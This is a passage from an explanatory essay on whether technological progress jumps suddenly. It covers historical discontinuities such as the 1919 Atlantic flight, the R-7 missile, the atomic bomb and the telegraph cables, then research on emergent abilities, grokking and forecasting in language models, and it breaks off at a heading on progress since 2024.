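Management researchers have found progress to be more uneven. In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied the minicomputer, cement and airline industries and concluded that long periods of small improvements alternate with occasional breakthroughs. They mainly wanted to know whether a breakthrough makes the skills of existing companies more valuable or obsolete. In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four industries and found that performance often stayed the same for a long time and then improved sharply, instead of following the smooth S-shaped curve they had expected from many textbooks.

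These findings seem to conflict with the smooth trends in cost, but part of the difference comes from how a jump is defined. AI Impacts gives the example of a measure that has risen by 2 units a year. If it stays at 600 for 50 years and then goes to 700 in a single day, it has made 50 years of progress in 50 years, so the discontinuity is zero. Sood and Tellis would count this as a step, and customers and competitors would probably see one too, especially if they believed the technology had stopped improving.

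Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, another idea from management research, describes products that start in a small market and improve quickly until they satisfy mainstream customers. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that such theories depend on how fast competing technologies improve relative to each other. An established company could suddenly lose its market to a product that had been improving at a constant rate for years.

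One reader of Sempere's post made a more general version of this objection. The reader argued that with enough hindsight and enough variables, researchers can make almost any development look continuous, and that it is more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups. European ships may have grown steadily, but their effects on the Aztecs were sudden. Sempere replied that he had not explained jumps away like this. For example, he had counted radar as a discontinuity even though it went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last.

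### Years of progress in a fast-moving field

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them harder to find where progress is already fast. At 3.1% a year, the slowest of the rates above, ten years of progress multiplies performance by about 1.4 and a century multiplies it by 21. At 65% a year, ten years multiplies it by about 150, and a century by nearly six billion trillion. An unusually ambitious bridge or tower can therefore produce a large discontinuity, but one is almost impossible in the fastest-moving technologies.

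This limits what we can infer about AI from the historical frequencies. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one commenter imagined a secret government project that spends about $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. By the commenter's calculation, this ten-thousandfold increase would put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power used for the largest AI systems, which is too small a lead for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity.

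## Which technological jumps came from thresholds, and what came before them?

AI Impacts found ten clear jumps that put a technology more than a century ahead of its trend. Some happened when a steadily improving technology met a minimum requirement. Others followed a new physical principle, or happened because somebody paid for something that engineers could probably have built earlier. The first kind most closely matches the argument from evolutionary thresholds, because continued steady improvement was enough to cause those jumps.

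### Aircraft that could not yet cross the ocean

Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, and by 1909 the quickest liner averaged about 26 knots. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots. AI Impacts calculates that this speed came 351 years earlier than the previous trend predicted. Since the record had risen by 80 knots in ten years, this implies that ships had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year.

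Grace attributes the jump to the range of aircraft. The Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer had a top speed of about 26 knots. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first planes flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles.

Suppose aircraft speed rose evenly from 26 to 106 knots over the next 16 years, or 5 knots a year. Ships needed about 23 years to gain 5 knots, so each year that aircraft still lacked the range added about 22 years of ship progress to the eventual jump. Over the 16 years, the aircraft's lead grew from six years to about 350.

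Aircraft speed records rose fairly smoothly in this period. AI Impacts finds no jump in them of more than ten years' worth of progress until 1956. The 1919 jump appeared only on a measure that ships had dominated. After aircraft took over the Atlantic record, no jump in passenger speed exceeded 25 years' worth of progress.

AI Impacts draws a different lesson from the same flight, describing it as a relatively fundamental change in how people crossed the Atlantic. Aircraft were a fundamental change, but they had existed since 1903 without affecting Atlantic travel, and the jump came only after 16 years of improvements.

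People expected an aeroplane to cross the Atlantic. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for a crossing before the First World War, and several crews were competing for it in 1919. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown, another crew had crossed in stages. The journey took more than ten days, slower than a liner, but the longest stage covered more than half of the ocean in about 15 hours. Anyone following the range of aircraft could see that a non-stop flight was close, and could have estimated its speed from existing planes, but no one could have predicted either from shipping records.

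### A missile that had to be fast

The need to cross the ocean determined the smallest possible jump for missiles. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, was the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots, with some uncertainty, and the jump at about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. By Grace's rough calculation, the shortest time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from 14 hours to 24 minutes.

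A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to be going fast enough to coast to its target. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees, the most efficient angle, travels a distance

R = 2u²/g,

where u is its horizontal speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The speed it needs is therefore √(gR/2).

| Distance | Horizontal speed needed |
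|---|---|
| 320 km (the range of Germany's V-2 rocket) | 2,400 knots |
| 1,000 km | 4,300 knots |
| 2,600 km (the shortest Atlantic crossing) | 6,900 knots |

AI Impacts calculates that the jump would have been less than a century of progress only if the intercontinental missile had travelled at less than 2,314 knots. At that speed it would have come down within 300 km, so no slow intercontinental missile could have come first.

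An engineer in 1944 could have worked out the size of this jump from the V-2. A missile that could cross the Atlantic would need eight times the V-2's range and therefore almost three times its speed, which is about 24 times the speed of the airliner that held the Atlantic record a year later. The date was harder to predict because it depended on how quickly rockets improved. They were improving fast. The V-2 reached a height of 85 km in 1942 and about 175 km in 1944, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018).

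Grace makes a similar point about forecasting, and adds that the jump was not inevitable. If aircraft had improved as quickly as rockets, they might have been just as fast by the time a missile could cross. But someone who compared the two trends could have seen that aircraft were improving more slowly.

### New principles

A new principle doesn't have to cause a jump. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that the first jet cars to beat cars with ordinary engines were not much faster. The land speed record then began rising by 164 miles per hour a year, up from 1.8. The telegraph, the atomic bomb and the 1987 superconductor did cause jumps, for different reasons.

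In 1858 the fastest ships took more than a week to carry a message across the Atlantic. The first transatlantic cable worked for only a few weeks, and took more than 16 hours to send a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria. At this rate, a 25-word message took about four hours, but Grace estimates that a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* reports a 2,085-year jump for a 140-character message, a somewhat arbitrary choice of length.

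By 1858, telegraphs already worked on land, and engineers had laid shorter cables under water. Widdicombe (2025) describes one from 1856 across the Cabot Strait in Canada, which became the first link in the transatlantic system. But a cable that stops 100 miles short of the other shore can't carry messages across, so spanning the whole ocean was an entry requirement for the telegraph, as it later was for aircraft. AI Impacts had expected jumps to be more likely on this measure because it excludes technologies that work only on land or over short distances.

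The same cables hardly stand out in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), which multiplies the capacity of a connection by its length. (The page has known errors, but AI Impacts thinks they probably don't affect this conclusion.)

The second working cable, in 1866, used the same principle and brought another jump of 1,335 years. It came eight years after the first, mainly because Cyrus Field, who led the project, had trouble raising money after that one failed. An attempt in 1865 also failed when the cable snapped with more than 1,000 miles laid. No transatlantic cable worked in the meantime, so eight years of improvements appeared in the record all at once.

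### Was the atomic bomb a threshold?

Explosives improved very slowly for about a thousand years, from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. In 1945 the atomic bomb Fat Man was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. People often treat this as the standard example of a threshold effect because the bomb depends on a chain reaction. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, the chain reaction probably wasn't the direct cause of the jump, and the more likely cause is that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones.

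On Grace's list, the richest chemical fuel, hydrogen, stores 142 megajoules per kilogram, and the poorest nuclear fuel, tritium, stores about 580,000. This gap alone can't explain why no weak atomic bomb came first, because a bomb's energy per kilogram can fall within it. Much of a bomb's weight isn't nuclear fuel, and much of the fuel doesn't react. Fat Man released about 21,000 megajoules per kilogram of bomb, and a worse bomb could have been even closer to TNT.

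Her explanation is that a bomb with too little nuclear material, or one that lets too many neutrons escape, doesn't produce a nuclear explosion. Gwern objected in the comments that very small nuclear explosions are possible. A bomb made from low-grade plutonium can blow itself apart early and release much less energy than intended, and the American Davy Crockett was equal to only about 10 tons of TNT. But the Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 35 kg, so it was still roughly 300 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. It also came well after 1945, so it doesn't show that a weak bomb would have been easier to build first. The new source of energy probably explains most of the size of the jump, and the need for a chain reaction helps explain why nobody built weaker nuclear bombs first.

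Physicists could calculate some of this in advance. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that a 5 kg uranium bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite and that a 1 kg bomb would be about 500 times weaker. They greatly underestimated how much uranium a bomb needs, but they understood how steeply its power depends on the amount.

People had little time to make such forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally didn't think nuclear weapons were possible until a few years before the first ones were built. Grace dates this change in opinion to about 1939. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on building them.

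Those costs are why the bomb didn't obviously provide more explosive power for the money. AI Impacts gives these estimates in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,400 |
| Atomic bombs by 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs by 1946, including the whole project | $111,000 |
| A later American plan for 3,000 weapons | $400 |

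The comparison makes the older explosives look cheaper than they were, because their prices leave out the rest of the bomb, and the last figure is very approximate. Still, someone who followed only the cost of explosive power would have had little reason to think anything had changed in 1945, even though a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

### A small surprise before a large one

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a threshold temperature specific to each material. The record for the highest such temperature jumped because researchers found new materials, not because of the threshold within each material.

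AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* describes a slow rise in the highest known superconducting temperature, from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to just under 30 in the 1980s. Physicists took the leading theory, from 1957, to imply a limit of about 30. In 1986 a ceramic containing copper and oxygen reached 35 kelvin, and in 1987 a related material reached 93. At the earlier average rate, the 58-kelvin rise from 35 to 93 would have taken about 140 years.

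The 1986 discovery was 26 years ahead of the trend, but Grace doesn't think this was clearly remarkable, since earlier progress had been uneven. It mattered mainly for theory, because the material passed the supposed limit, which gave physicists good reason to test others like it. Someone watching only the temperatures could have missed this, since the new record was modest. Physicists had about a year's warning, but they could hardly have predicted how far the record would rise, because nobody had a formula for the new materials like the one that connects a missile's range and speed.

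### Paying for what others could have built

The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was 692 feet long and weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Iron hulls had made larger ships possible, and the longest wooden warships of the time, at about 335 feet, were already too weak for their length. But iron can't fully explain the jump, because an iron liner launched in 1855 was the largest ship in the world at the time, and AI Impacts finds it was only slightly bigger than the largest warships.

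The *Great Eastern* is much less surprising next to the *Great Western* and the *Great Britain*, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel also designed. According to The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size*, his ships grew from 1,340 gross tons in 1838 to 3,270 in 1845 and 18,915 in 1860, the year the site gives for the *Great Eastern*'s completion. That is growth of about 14% a year between the first two ships and 12% a year between the last two. Three ships make a very short trend, but somebody following Brunel would have had more warning than somebody following the Royal Navy. The size of the jump also depends on the measure. The *Great Eastern* was not quite twice as long as earlier ships, and *Discontinuous Progress* puts the jump in length at only about 40 years.

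The ship was a commercial failure. It took in $120,000 on its American venture, though the company had expected $700,000, and its holds were never full. AI Impacts attributes its size to new technology and poor financial decisions.

Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 also gave up a great deal for its record. It fired shells 42 km high and about 130 km away, but the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. It was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, though she isn't sure. AI Impacts puts the jump at 227 years, but says that guns it doesn't know about from between 1893 and 1918 could have made progress more gradual.

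Willingness to spend may also explain part of two other large jumps. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 crosses an unusually valuable stretch of water, but its designer also relied on a new and unconfirmed theory that allowed a much thinner deck. The Pyramid of Djoser began a short series of pyramids, and nobody built anything taller than the tallest of them for nearly 4,000 years.

Long pauses before the next record are common in this group. Nobody built a longer ship than the *Great Eastern* until 1899, and no projectile went higher than the Paris Gun's until 1942. By contrast, the record for superconductors rose again within a year. We would expect a pause if one buyer paid for an extreme result and nobody else wanted to, although the Paris Gun's record may also have lasted because the peace treaty of 1919 banned Germany from having guns like it.

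### What people foresaw

The table compares seven of the jumps on the five conditions for a threshold without visible precursors: (1) a steep outcome, (2) almost no effect below the threshold, (3) no measured sign that rises beforehand, (4) widely spaced observations, and (5) nobody working towards the outcome.

| Event | Main cause | What rose beforehand | Conditions that held | Did people foresee it? |
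|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph cable, 1858 | New principle, delayed by an entry requirement | Land telegraphs, shorter undersea cables | 1, 2, 4 | Yes, its backers had already tried in 1857 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Willingness to spend, helped by iron hulls | Size of Brunel's ships | No threshold | Its builders did, but they misjudged demand |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Willingness to give up accuracy and power | Few known records | No threshold | Only its makers; Parisians at first thought the shells came from the air |
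| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Entry requirement for range | Speed and range of aircraft | 1, 2, 4 | Yes, there was a prize for it |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | New principle with a minimum amount of material | Neutron multiplication, in secret | 1, 2, 4, and 3 for outsiders | Some physicists did from about 1939; the public did not |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Entry requirement for range, which demanded speed | Speed and range of rockets | 1, 2, 4 | Yes, its designers planned for 13,000 knots |
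| Superconductor, 1987 | New class of materials | A smaller record in 1986 | No smooth underlying quantity | Not before 1986, when theory seemed to forbid it |

The fourth condition always holds when there is a strict minimum, because a transition with no width has no intermediate point to observe. Of the ten large jumps, only the flight and the missile are clear cases of a threshold within one paradigm. Including the two telegraph cables would bring the total to four.

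In each of these cases, people were working towards the result and could measure their progress. Each had precursors that were visible, at least to people following the right technology. But the sample could hardly have included a jump without precursors, because it leaves out the first results on new measures and consists mostly of machines built on purpose.

### Old technology in a new use

A technology can also seem to appear suddenly because people find a new use for it. Daniel Levinthal, a management researcher, argued this in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998), comparing the process to the formation of a new species. A new species may differ little from its ancestors when it first separates from them, but it then develops quickly because its new surroundings favour different traits and offer different resources.

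His main example is wireless communication. Heinrich Hertz built the first equipment in the 1880s to study electromagnetic waves in a laboratory. Turning it into a wireless telegraph took fairly modest changes, but telegraph users cared about distance, which had mattered little to Hertz, and would pay for it. Wireless telephones then needed continuous waves that could carry a voice, and broadcasting later used much of the same equipment to reach a new audience. In each new use, rapid development followed a small technical step.

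This fits AI Impacts' data, in which radio was probably not a jump in message speed. Cables were already fast, and radio was valuable because it could reach places without a cable, such as ships at sea. Two of the large jumps also depended on vehicles built for another purpose. Alcock and Brown flew a converted bomber, and the *Great Eastern*, which had failed as a passenger ship, laid the telegraph cable of 1866.

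If Levinthal is right, the precursors of a sudden change may be in a different market from the one it affects. Someone studying long-distance communication in 1890 would have had to look in physics laboratories and compare what the equipment there could already do with what a possible new use required.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr puts more weight on radical ideas in *Punctuated Equilibria and Technological Progress* (1990). He distinguishes macroinventions, radical new ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, small improvements to existing techniques. Microinventions bring most of the gains in productivity, but their returns eventually diminish unless a macroinvention gives people something new to improve. Technology therefore changes in bursts, somewhat as species do in the theory of punctuated equilibrium.

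The large jumps could come years after the macroinventions that led to them. The aeroplane was a macroinvention of 1903, but it had no effect on the Atlantic crossing record until microinventions had given it enough range. The atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. A forecaster who treated a radical idea as the sign of a coming jump would have been right to expect both jumps, but could have been wrong about the timing by a decade.

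## Do abilities appear suddenly as a neural network is trained or enlarged?

Neural networks are easier to study than ships or hominins because researchers can save copies of a network during training, test them later, and train larger networks in the same way. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its average prediction error, the loss, falls smoothly as developers use more training compute, but particular skills may improve less smoothly.

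### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected examples of skills that don't improve smoothly. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Performance stays close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rises well above it.

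OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, could do almost no three-digit addition until they had 13 billion parameters, and needed 175 billion to add numbers with four or five digits. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models from several developers did no better than guessing when they had about 10 billion parameters or fewer, but did much better when they had 70 to 280 billion.

The closest match to the argument from thresholds is a test called Word in Context, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when it was given one example first. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and without the changes they had proposed, so scaling up the existing approach was enough. But PaLM used about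 eight times as much compute as the largest GPT-3 model, and the next smaller PaLM had only 62 billion parameters, so nobody knows how gradual the improvement was in between.

Wei and colleagues don't treat these sizes as fixed. Better training data can give a smaller model the same ability. Following instructions had seemed to require a large model, but other researchers soon got small models to do it.

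### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced many of these jumps to how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a test requires a five-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is right. If mistakes in different digits are independent, the chance of getting credit is the product of the chances of getting each digit right, just as the chance that a machine runs is the product of the chances that each part works when it needs them all.

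| Chance of getting each digit right | Correct digits, on average | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% |

The second improvement adds half as many correct digits as the first, but it adds more fully correct answers.

The same calculation works with the loss. If a model's loss on each digit is l, it gets a digit right with probability e^(−l) and a whole answer of n digits right with probability e^(−nl). Suppose the loss halves each time a model becomes ten times larger. If one model gets 3% of five-digit answers right, the next three get 18%, 42% and 65%. For ten-digit answers, reaching each of these percentages takes a model ten times larger. Longer answers therefore keep the score near zero up to a larger model size, but they don't make the rise steeper on a logarithmic scale of model size.

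Large gaps in size between models make the rise look more sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues could use four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. Under the same assumptions, a 26-fold increase in size would raise the score on five-digit answers from 3% to 27%.

They asked these models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, the share that were fully correct seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would need changing to correct them, performance improved smoothly. When they used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance on the original score. A short test can easily miss this, because a model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly has a 90% chance of getting none of 100 questions right.

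Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities identified there appeared under just two scoring methods, one requiring an exact match and the other counting only the model's top choice among several options. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps in multiple-choice scores disappeared under a score based on the probability the model gave each option.

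This is strong evidence that scoring explains some jumps, but it doesn't mean that 92% of the claimed abilities disappeared under another score. The 92% describes how researchers had scored those abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues could directly check the effect of changing the score only for GPT-3's arithmetic and LaMDA's multiple-choice answers.

Wei and colleagues had already found a similar pattern on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss improved even among small models whose scores were close to random. They noted that this improvement still didn't let anyone predict the model size at which the score would rise.

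### Jumps that remain under other scores

People often need the whole answer to be right. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't reach the right person, and a computer program with one wrong symbol may not run. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about policy, where the outcome that matters may itself be all-or-nothing. In such cases, testers can follow a smooth score for single digits as an early sign, but usefulness still rises steeply.

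Some bends in performance curves also remain when tests are scored more gradually. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exams and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

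For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount. This probability began to improve at about the same loss. A third measure, the Brier score, improved earlier, but only up to the level reached by giving each of the four options a 25% chance on every question.

Performance climbed gradually after the loss fell below 2.2, so the curve bent but did not jump. Models of different sizes performed about equally well when they had the same loss, which makes loss a better gauge than size. Unlike with Fermi's ratio, though, nobody knew the critical value in advance. Du and colleagues found it by testing models on both sides of it. Another skill could have a different threshold, and loss values aren't directly comparable between models trained on different text.

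### Sudden changes inside a network

Researchers have also found abrupt changes during the training of a single model. If an article mentions "Dr Okafor" and "Dr" appears again later, a good model can predict that "Okafor" will follow. Using earlier text in this way is called in-context learning. One mechanism for it is an induction head, a part of the network that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

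Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, in models of every size with more than one layer. Most of the models' in-context learning appears at the same time. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss early and late in a text, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the change. When they altered the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, in-context learning improved at that point instead.

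The change also shows as a bump in the overall loss, which is unusual. If a model learns 10,000 skills that each account for an equal share of the possible improvement, suddenly gaining one provides only one ten-thousandth of that improvement. The overall loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the model gains every skill abruptly. Induction heads are easier to see because they help with so much of the text.

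In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such changes in Pythia, a set of small language models with copies saved at many points in training. They tested five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between runs.

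Within one training run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the network and the next. For most of the run, copies were saved every 1,000 steps out of 143,000, so such a jump took less than 1% of training.

Baherwani and colleagues then tested the attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use. They took the selection patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy after the jump and imposed them on the copy before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one did. The experiment is a little like giving Lenski's ancestral bacteria the finished DNA for eating citrate. It shows that much of what the skill needed was already present before the jump. But the researchers could not have known which patterns to impose without the later copy.

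They also trained small networks on an artificial task in which each output depended on three of 16 inputs. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped each time a network learned which inputs mattered for one of the outputs. When the researchers steered a network's attention towards the right inputs, it learned smoothly and almost instantly, so the hard part seems to have been finding those inputs.

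*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes that occurred together on several continuous measures, including word length. There is good evidence that small models learn simple skills abruptly. A broad ability that combines many such skills could still improve gradually if the model learns them at different times.

### Grokking

A network can also learn its training examples long before it finds a general rule. One example is clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers train a small network on some of these sums, usually with a prime number in place of 12, and test it on the rest. It soon gets every training example right but does badly on the others, apparently because it has memorised the answers. If training continues for thousands more steps, the network may suddenly get almost all of the other sums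 right. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network adds numbers. It represents them as rotations around a circle and combines them with trigonometric identities, using a small number of "key frequencies". The researchers then measured two kinds of error in copies of the network from earlier in training. Restricted loss is the error after they removed all frequencies except the key ones, which shows how well the general method works by itself. Excluded loss is the error after they removed only the key frequencies, which shows how well the network does without that method.

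Both measures improved continuously before the visible jump. The network developed the general method while its test score hardly changed, and the score rose once the method was complete enough to replace memorisation.

A common explanation is that the two solutions compete. Training usually includes a penalty on large parameters, which favours whichever solution gets the same results with smaller ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI systems work internally, reports that researchers have used this explanation to correctly predict new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses the general solution after learning it.

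According to the same review, researchers typically derive such progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues' measures tracked a real precursor, but nobody could have calculated them before working out which frequencies mattered. Blount also had the benefit of hindsight when he studied his frozen bacteria.

### Can anyone see grokking coming?

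In 2026, several researchers looked for warning signs that don't require the finished mechanism. Xu (2026) explains in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that ordinary scores don't help, because a network that does perfectly on its training examples and badly on new ones may be about to grok or may never do so. Xu's earlier work instead measured curvature, which describes how the loss bends when the parameters move sideways from their main path during training. The curvature increased by a factor of 10 to 1,000, beginning 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. Suppressing the sideways movement prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner.

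A useful sign must also distinguish networks that will grok from those that won't. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) describes a measure of how training updates spread through a network, and reports that it separated the two groups 100 to 200 epochs ahead (an epoch is one pass through the training examples). But the measure crossed its critical value in opposite directions on the study's two tasks, so a tester with a new task might not know which direction to watch for.

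In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026), another measure fell across the grokking transition in 10 of 12 runs and rose in the other two. Watching for a fall would have missed the transition in those two runs.

According to *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a better measure would have to come before the transition, help cause it, predict it with known accuracy, and have a threshold that stays the same across tasks and runs. The paper proposes a candidate and finds no earlier account that meets all of these requirements. Researchers haven't even agreed that grokking is a true phase transition, according to the review of earlier work in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026).

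These studies mostly use small networks and simple problems with known answers, and the researchers could choose in advance which ability to test. A developer who trains a large model on much of the internet can test for many abilities, but can't prepare a test for one that nobody has thought of.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Developers usually train only one model of each size, which can make a gradual change look sudden. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many otherwise identical models with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size.

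At many sizes, some networks learned a method that also worked for longer numbers, others did not, and few were in between. As the networks became larger, the share that succeeded rose fairly gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

Suppose 10% of training runs produce an ability at one model size, 40% at the next and 80% at the third. If a developer trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures and then a success, and the developer may conclude that the ability has a threshold at the third size. The 40% average at the second size comes from a mix of models that have the ability and models that lack it, not from models that have each partly acquired it.

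The researchers also found a real threshold, but it came earlier. No network with only one layer could handle the longer numbers, however wide it was. As they added layers, highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three, although most runs at that depth still didn't succeed. Three layers gave the network enough capacity, but whether it learned the right method still depended on luck.

Repeated training runs can therefore reveal a precursor that a single run would probably miss. If 10% of runs at a given model size succeed, 20 runs have an 88% chance of including at least one success. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computing for one current frontier training run costs about $500 million, so developers can afford to repeat runs this way only with much smaller models.

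Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters in larger language models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced some of the final layers with random values, and trained 80 versions of each on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the smaller models split into one group that scored close to zero and another that scored 25% or more. All the larger models scored around 25% or better. The models near zero did worse than guessing because they failed to give valid multiple-choice answers. The split therefore largely reflects whether a model learned the format of the test, and is weaker evidence on whether knowledge or reasoning appears suddenly.

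The clusters also appeared when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU questions, so strict scoring did not create them, but loss on the training data formed a single smooth cluster. This complicates Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss perform alike. They compared models of different sizes rather than many runs of the same model, and runs with similar overall loss may still differ in a particular skill.

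### Forecasting a skill before models show it

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when a skill would appear by using only models that did not yet have it. They gave these models extra training on examples of the task, known as fine-tuning, and found that the skill then appeared in weaker models. More examples moved the threshold further. Across different amounts of data, the threshold fitted the formula

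E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where E is the loss at which the skill appears after fine-tuning on D examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. To predict when a model would have the skill without fine-tuning, they extended the curve down to the few examples that a user might put in a prompt.

They fitted the curve to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, measured in loss. They then used fewer and fewer copies to see how far ahead the method could predict. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, which allows a rough conversion from compute to time.

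| Test | Extra compute before the skill appears | Warning time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 5 months |

When models already have some skill at a task, OpenAI has predicted their performance across a thousandfold increase in compute, an increase that would take more than four years at this rate. Snell and colleagues say their own results fall far short of that range and that high-stakes decisions may need more advance warning.

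All four tests covered skills that larger models were known to have, so the experiment can't show how often the method would predict a skill that never appears. Snell and colleagues also made a real forecast. They predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming test, at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

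Researchers have also tried to predict emergent abilities from other evidence. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) combines scores on standard tests into general measures of ability. It used these to accurately predict performance on four supposedly emergent BIG-Bench tasks, even when it used only models that did poorly on them. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) tries to detect very low success rates, but reports that it only fitted curves to tasks with emergence and was still far from predicting them. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a third approach, which uses simpler related tasks, and reports that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

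Bengio and colleagues say that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. It is also unclear whether the new methods will make the leaps easier to forecast. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a later survey, still describes their suddenness as contested.

The forecasting methods can give warning only about a task that somebody has already chosen to test, and fine-tuning also requires examples of it. Whether a test reveals an ability also depends on how people prompt the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a sudden jump in models' ability to add large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. At least part of that ability must have been in the models already, because a prompt doesn't change their parameters. A tester who had asked only for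 the final answer would have seen little sign of it.

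## Do current AI trends show a threshold being approached?

Developers can't afford to train a frontier model 20 times to see how often an ability appears, but outsiders can test each new model and compare it with earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can handle. An approaching threshold might show up in these broad measures, but they might also rise smoothly while a narrower ability changes abruptly.

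### Faster progress since 2024

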